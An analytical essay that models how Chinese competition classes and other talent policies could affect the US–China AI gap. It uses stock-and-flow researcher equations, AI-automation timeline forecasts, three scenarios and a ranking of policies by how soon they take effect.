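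China is also further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

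Reasonable measures put China between two and eight months behind the United States, so the analyst has to choose a measure before looking at the results. A suitable outcome to forecast would be the average gap during 2033 between the dates when publicly available American and Chinese models reached the same score on private tests. This leaves out unreleased models, which may have reached those scores earlier.

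### A stock-and-flow model of researchers

A stock-and-flow model works like a bath with the taps on and the plug out. The stock is the number of researchers who work in a country, and the flows are the people who join and leave each year:

R(t + 1) = R(t) × (1 − q) + G × k + A

- R(t) is the number of researchers in year t.
- q is the share of them who emigrate, retire or change field each year.
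- G is the number of new researchers whom the country's universities produce each year.
- k is the share of those new researchers who take their first research job at home.
- A is the number who arrive from abroad each year.

The worked example below counts authors at the NeurIPS conference, for want of a better count of frontier researchers. The stocks and retention rates come from the earlier estimates for 2025, while the other inputs are assumptions:

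| Input | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| R, researchers in 2025 | 10,400 | 8,800 |
| q, share who leave each year | 8% | 8% |
| G, new home-trained researchers a year | 3,600 | 800 |
| k, retention rate | 69% | 89% |
| A, arrivals a year | 100 | 1,400 |

China's total in 2026 is then 10,400 × 0.92 + 3,600 × 0.69 + 100, or about 12,150. By 2033 it reaches 21,100, against 17,400 for the United States. Growth slows because a larger stock loses more people each year. If the flows never changed, China's total would level off at about 32,300.

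A new talent programme adds a term to the equation once its first pupils finish their education:

extra researchers a year = N × p × e × k

N is the number of pupils selected, p is the share of them who become researchers, e is the part of their success that the programme caused, and k is the retention rate for its alumni. G already includes pupils who would have become researchers anyway, so including every alumnus here would count them twice.

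Suppose that China doubled the intake of its competition classes by selecting another 100,000 pupils a year. The least certain input is p, but the conference's author count gives a rough ceiling. About 14,600 of the 2025 authors took their first degree in China, which is just under 1,000 per birth year if they are spread over 15 years. Even if all of them had attended a competition class, p would be only about 1%, or 1,000 of the current 100,000 pupils a year.

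If half of them had, p would be 0.5%. With a programme effect of 17.5% (the middle of the central range) and a retention rate of 60%, the additional classes would give China about 52 researchers a year. That estimate is probably too high, because a second 100,000 pupils would on average be less able than the first.

### When a pupil selected in 2026 reaches a laboratory

The delay depends on two ages:

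year of arrival = year of selection + age at first research job − age at selection

A pupil selected at 15 in 2026 starts university at 18 in 2029 and finishes a first degree at 22 in 2033. A doctorate takes another five or six years, so a pupil who needs one finishes in 2038 or 2039. Some people start research sooner, such as the DeepSeek intern who was 21, but few of these pupils will do frontier research before 2032.

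The effect builds slowly because each year brings only one new group of alumni. In the example, doubling the Chinese intake from 2026 adds 52 researchers in 2033, or 0.25% of the country's total. By 2038 it has added about 260, or 1%. If all the alumni needed six-year doctorates, the doubling would have added no researchers by 2038.

### How soon AI could replace researchers

Some forecasters expect AI to take over research long before 2033. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The group defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It puts the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially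 slows development on purpose.

The main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also extended several trends separately, including how much AI speeds up researchers' work. Most of these methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

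AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Even the group's most aggressive model at that time put the chance of the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's estimate three months later at under 4%. Because such forecasts can move this far within months, the calculation should use a set of probabilities rather than a single date.

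The available slower forecasts are older. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*. At that pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, not counting AI's own help with research. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

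*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) was more cautious still. The length of software tasks that AI could complete had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. Greenblatt thought progress was somewhat faster than before but "not much faster", and saw no very large jumps. METR's newer estimate weakens the argument that progress had sped up only modestly.

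A test by Epoch AI provides better current evidence for caution (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026, Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new employee would have. None could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The models did best at coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. If those skills remain difficult for AI, people will be useful in research for longer than the 2027 forecast implies.

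Even mid-2029 is four years before the pupils selected in 2026 can finish a first degree. A deliberate slowdown in AI development may be the most likely way for human researchers to remain important into the late 2030s. Lifland and colleagues call for one, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

An analyst can account for this uncertainty by multiplying a programme's effect by the chance that human researchers will still matter in the chosen year. If that chance is 20% for 2038, the expected effect falls from 260 extra Chinese researchers to 52.

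### Converting researchers into months

Given China's current shortage of computing power, the CES formula implies that 1% more researchers would raise its research effort by 0.65% if the elasticity of substitution between people and chips is 2.58, by 0.33% if it is 1, and by almost nothing if it is 0.1. The examples below use 0.33% as the central value.

The effect on the gap depends on whether China develops its models independently or follows the United States. If each country progresses at a speed proportional to its own research effort, then

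months gained = months elapsed × proportional rise in effort

On this assumption, 3% more effort over ten years would gain China 3.6 months, which is more than the present gap on Raschka's measure. If China instead mainly reproduces what American laboratories have already achieved, extra effort only shortens the time it takes to do so:

months gained ≈ present gap × proportional rise in effort

For a three-month gap, 3% more effort would then gain about three days.

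The record so far better fits a China that follows the United States than one that advances independently. With several times less computing power, an independent China should have fallen further behind each year. Yet Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in an earlier estimate and four months for early 2026. Several of the main open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

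More researchers can help a follower catch up sooner, but a follower cannot take the lead without making advances of its own. Some Chinese laboratories do make such advances, so China is probably neither a pure follower nor fully independent, and an analyst should report the forecast under both assumptions.

### Old programmes and new ones

Wu's claim that China's talent classes are already producing results is about people selected years ago. A DeepSeek researcher who is 28 in 2026 was 15 in 2013. Any effect the classes had on that person is not evidence of how soon a class that opens in 2027 could help.

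To estimate the effect of the old classes, suppose again that half of China's 10,400 researchers attended them. If the classes caused 10–25% of these people's success, the classes account for 520 to 1,300 researchers, or 5–12.5% of the total. At the middle of that range, China's research effort is about 3% higher than it would have been without the classes.

The United States benefits too. About 35% of researchers at American institutions, roughly 3,100 people, earned their first degree in China. Under the same assumptions, the classes account for 150 to 390 of them, or 2–4% of the American total.

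The old classes could therefore have had a modest effect on the current US–China competition, but the one-half share is a guess and the true share could be far lower.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below use the same starting figures but different years and conditions:

| | Research automated by 2028 | Progress into the late 2030s | Fewer Chinese researchers move to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
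| Year of forecast | 2028 | 2038 | 2033 |
| Researchers in China | 15,200 | 24,900 | 24,400 |
| Researchers in the United States | 12,700 | 20,400 | 14,100 |
| Added by doubling the Chinese classes from 2026 | 0 | About 260 | About 50 |
| Input that moves the result most | Computing power and access to the leader's methods | Computing power | The fall in migration, and where the researchers go instead |

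**If AI automates research by 2028**, pupils selected at 15 in 2026 will still be at school, so doubling the classes changes nothing. Existing researchers matter mainly because they help to decide which country automates research first. After that, each laboratory's research depends on how many AI researchers its chips can run, which favours the United States.

A gap of a few months also matters more when progress accelerates. If automation makes research five times as fast, a three-month lead is worth 15 months of progress at the old speed. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself. A successful theft could remove most of the lead at once, whereas the past effect of the classes is worth about three days if China is following.

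**Progress into the late 2030s.** This scenario is the most favourable to school programmes, because the pupils have time to grow up. The table shows what several changes would do by 2038, with an elasticity of 1. The second and third changes begin in 2027:

| Change | Researchers in China | China's research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the competition classes from 2026 | +1% | +0.3% |
| Raising the retention rate from 69% to 80% | +13% | +4% |
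| 80% fall in Chinese arrivals in the United States, with all of them staying in China | +19% | +6% |
| Doubling China's computing power | 0 | +59% |

Computing power has the largest effect on the result across the range of elasticity estimates, since doubling it raises research effort by 32% to 100%. Retention has the next largest effect among the changes that China could make itself. The long-run gap may also depend on who can keep paying for chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

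For the classes, a complete answer might read: "By 2038, doubling the intake from 2026 will have added 120 to 430 researchers in China, compared with leaving those pupils in ordinary schools, and shortened the gap by 0 to 16 days, most likely less than a week." The ranges reflect uncertainty about the programme's effect, retention and the value of researchers without chips. If 1% of the pupils became researchers instead of 0.5%, the gap would shorten by at most about a month.

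**Fewer Chinese researchers move to the United States.** Suppose that 750 of the 1,400 researchers who arrive each year come from China, and that this number falls by 80% from 2027. The United States then loses 600 arrivals a year, and by 2033 it has 3,300 (19%) fewer researchers than it would have had. If those researchers all stay in China, the Chinese total is 16% higher.

With an elasticity of 1, American research effort falls by about 7% and Chinese effort rises by 5%. Over the seven years, China would gain about seven months if the two countries progressed independently, but only four days if it were following the United States. The choice between these two assumptions changes the result more than any count of people. If half of the researchers went to Canada, Europe or Singapore instead, China's total would rise by 8% and the American loss would be the same.

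American schools could not make up the difference in time. If 89% of home-trained researchers stayed, American universities would have to produce about 670 more of them a year, an increase of 84%, to replace 600 arrivals a year. The first researchers from a new programme for 15-year-olds would be available in 2033 at the earliest.

### Signs that should change the forecast

An analyst should write down in advance what would change the forecast, because almost any news can seem to confirm it afterwards.

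| Sign | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A Chinese model is the first to reach a new high score on private tests | Give more weight to independent progress, which makes researchers in China count for more |
| AI-driven acceleration falls back towards zero in new METR estimates | Move probability to later years, when new pupils could contribute |
| Leading laboratories stop hiring new graduates | Reduce or remove the contribution of later intakes |
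| Far fewer Chinese students start American doctorates | Move towards the migration scenario, even if conference counts have not changed |
| China's share of new computing power moves well away from 10% | Recalculate what an extra researcher contributes |
| Governments agree to slow frontier development | Extend the forecast into the late 2030s |
| A study traces competition-class pupils into AI research | Replace the guess of 0.5% |

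Computing figures need the most frequent updates. New AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Counts of researchers change more slowly and appear late. Carnegie published its analysis of the 2025 conference in September 2026, and many of the researchers it covered had chosen their country years earlier.

### Common errors in these forecasts

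Medals belong in the estimate only as evidence about p, the share of selected pupils who become researchers, and not as a measure of capability. Even if medallists became frontier researchers at a rate of 7%, the highest that the data on their jobs would support, China's four medallists at the 2026 informatics olympiad would add an expected total of about 0.3 frontier researchers, and not until the early 2030s.

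**Extending a trend without limit** can produce an implausible forecast. The number of NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions grew from about 600 in 2019 to 10,400 in 2025, or 61% a year. At that rate, there would be 13 million by 2040, more than the number of pupils who sat the gaokao in 2026. The stock-and-flow model avoids this error because the analyst must specify where each year's new researchers come from.

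Trends in the gap between models can mislead in the same way. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin measured how long open models had taken to catch up with closed ones and predicted the date when an open model would reach the frontier. On that date, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure.

A forecast can go wrong by treating talk of a race as evidence of one. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead. The article cited a test of front-end coding, which means programming what users see. A joint British and American government evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the model was significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity.

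Headlines can also present talent as the cause before anyone has measured its effect, as in CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026). Carnegie Endowment likewise calls competition over models "essentially a proxy competition for talent", although its data count researchers without measuring what they contribute. Better evidence of a race would be a government or company changing its spending or safety rules in response to a rival's actions. That would show that the two were competing, but not that school programmes would decide the result.

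### Which policies could act soonest

The table ranks policies by when they could first affect frontier research, if they began in 2027. The later dates are for people who need a doctorate:

| Policy | First effect |
|---|---|
| Allow or restrict chip sales | 2027 |
| Change visas, pay or access to chips for working researchers | 2027 |
| Recruit doctoral students who are close to finishing | 2027–28 |
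| Admit gifted pupils to university at 16 | 2031, or 2036–37 |
| Add undergraduate places in AI | 2031, or 2036–37 |
| Fund new doctoral places | 2032–33 |
| Open competition classes for 15-year-olds | 2034, or 2039–40 |
| Search for talent among 12-year-olds | 2037, or 2042–43 |
| Test every child of about seven | About 2042, or 2047–48 |

Early university entry is the fastest of the measures aimed at schoolchildren, because it removes two years of waiting. New doctoral places could help within six years, but only if universities have enough supervisors and computing power for the extra students.

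The fast policies are also the easiest to reverse. A court or a new president can change a visa rule within months, and researchers who doubt that a rule will last may hesitate to move. Someone who becomes a researcher because of a school programme might work for forty years. If people remain important in research, a slow programme could eventually add more than a visa scheme that lasts one presidential term.
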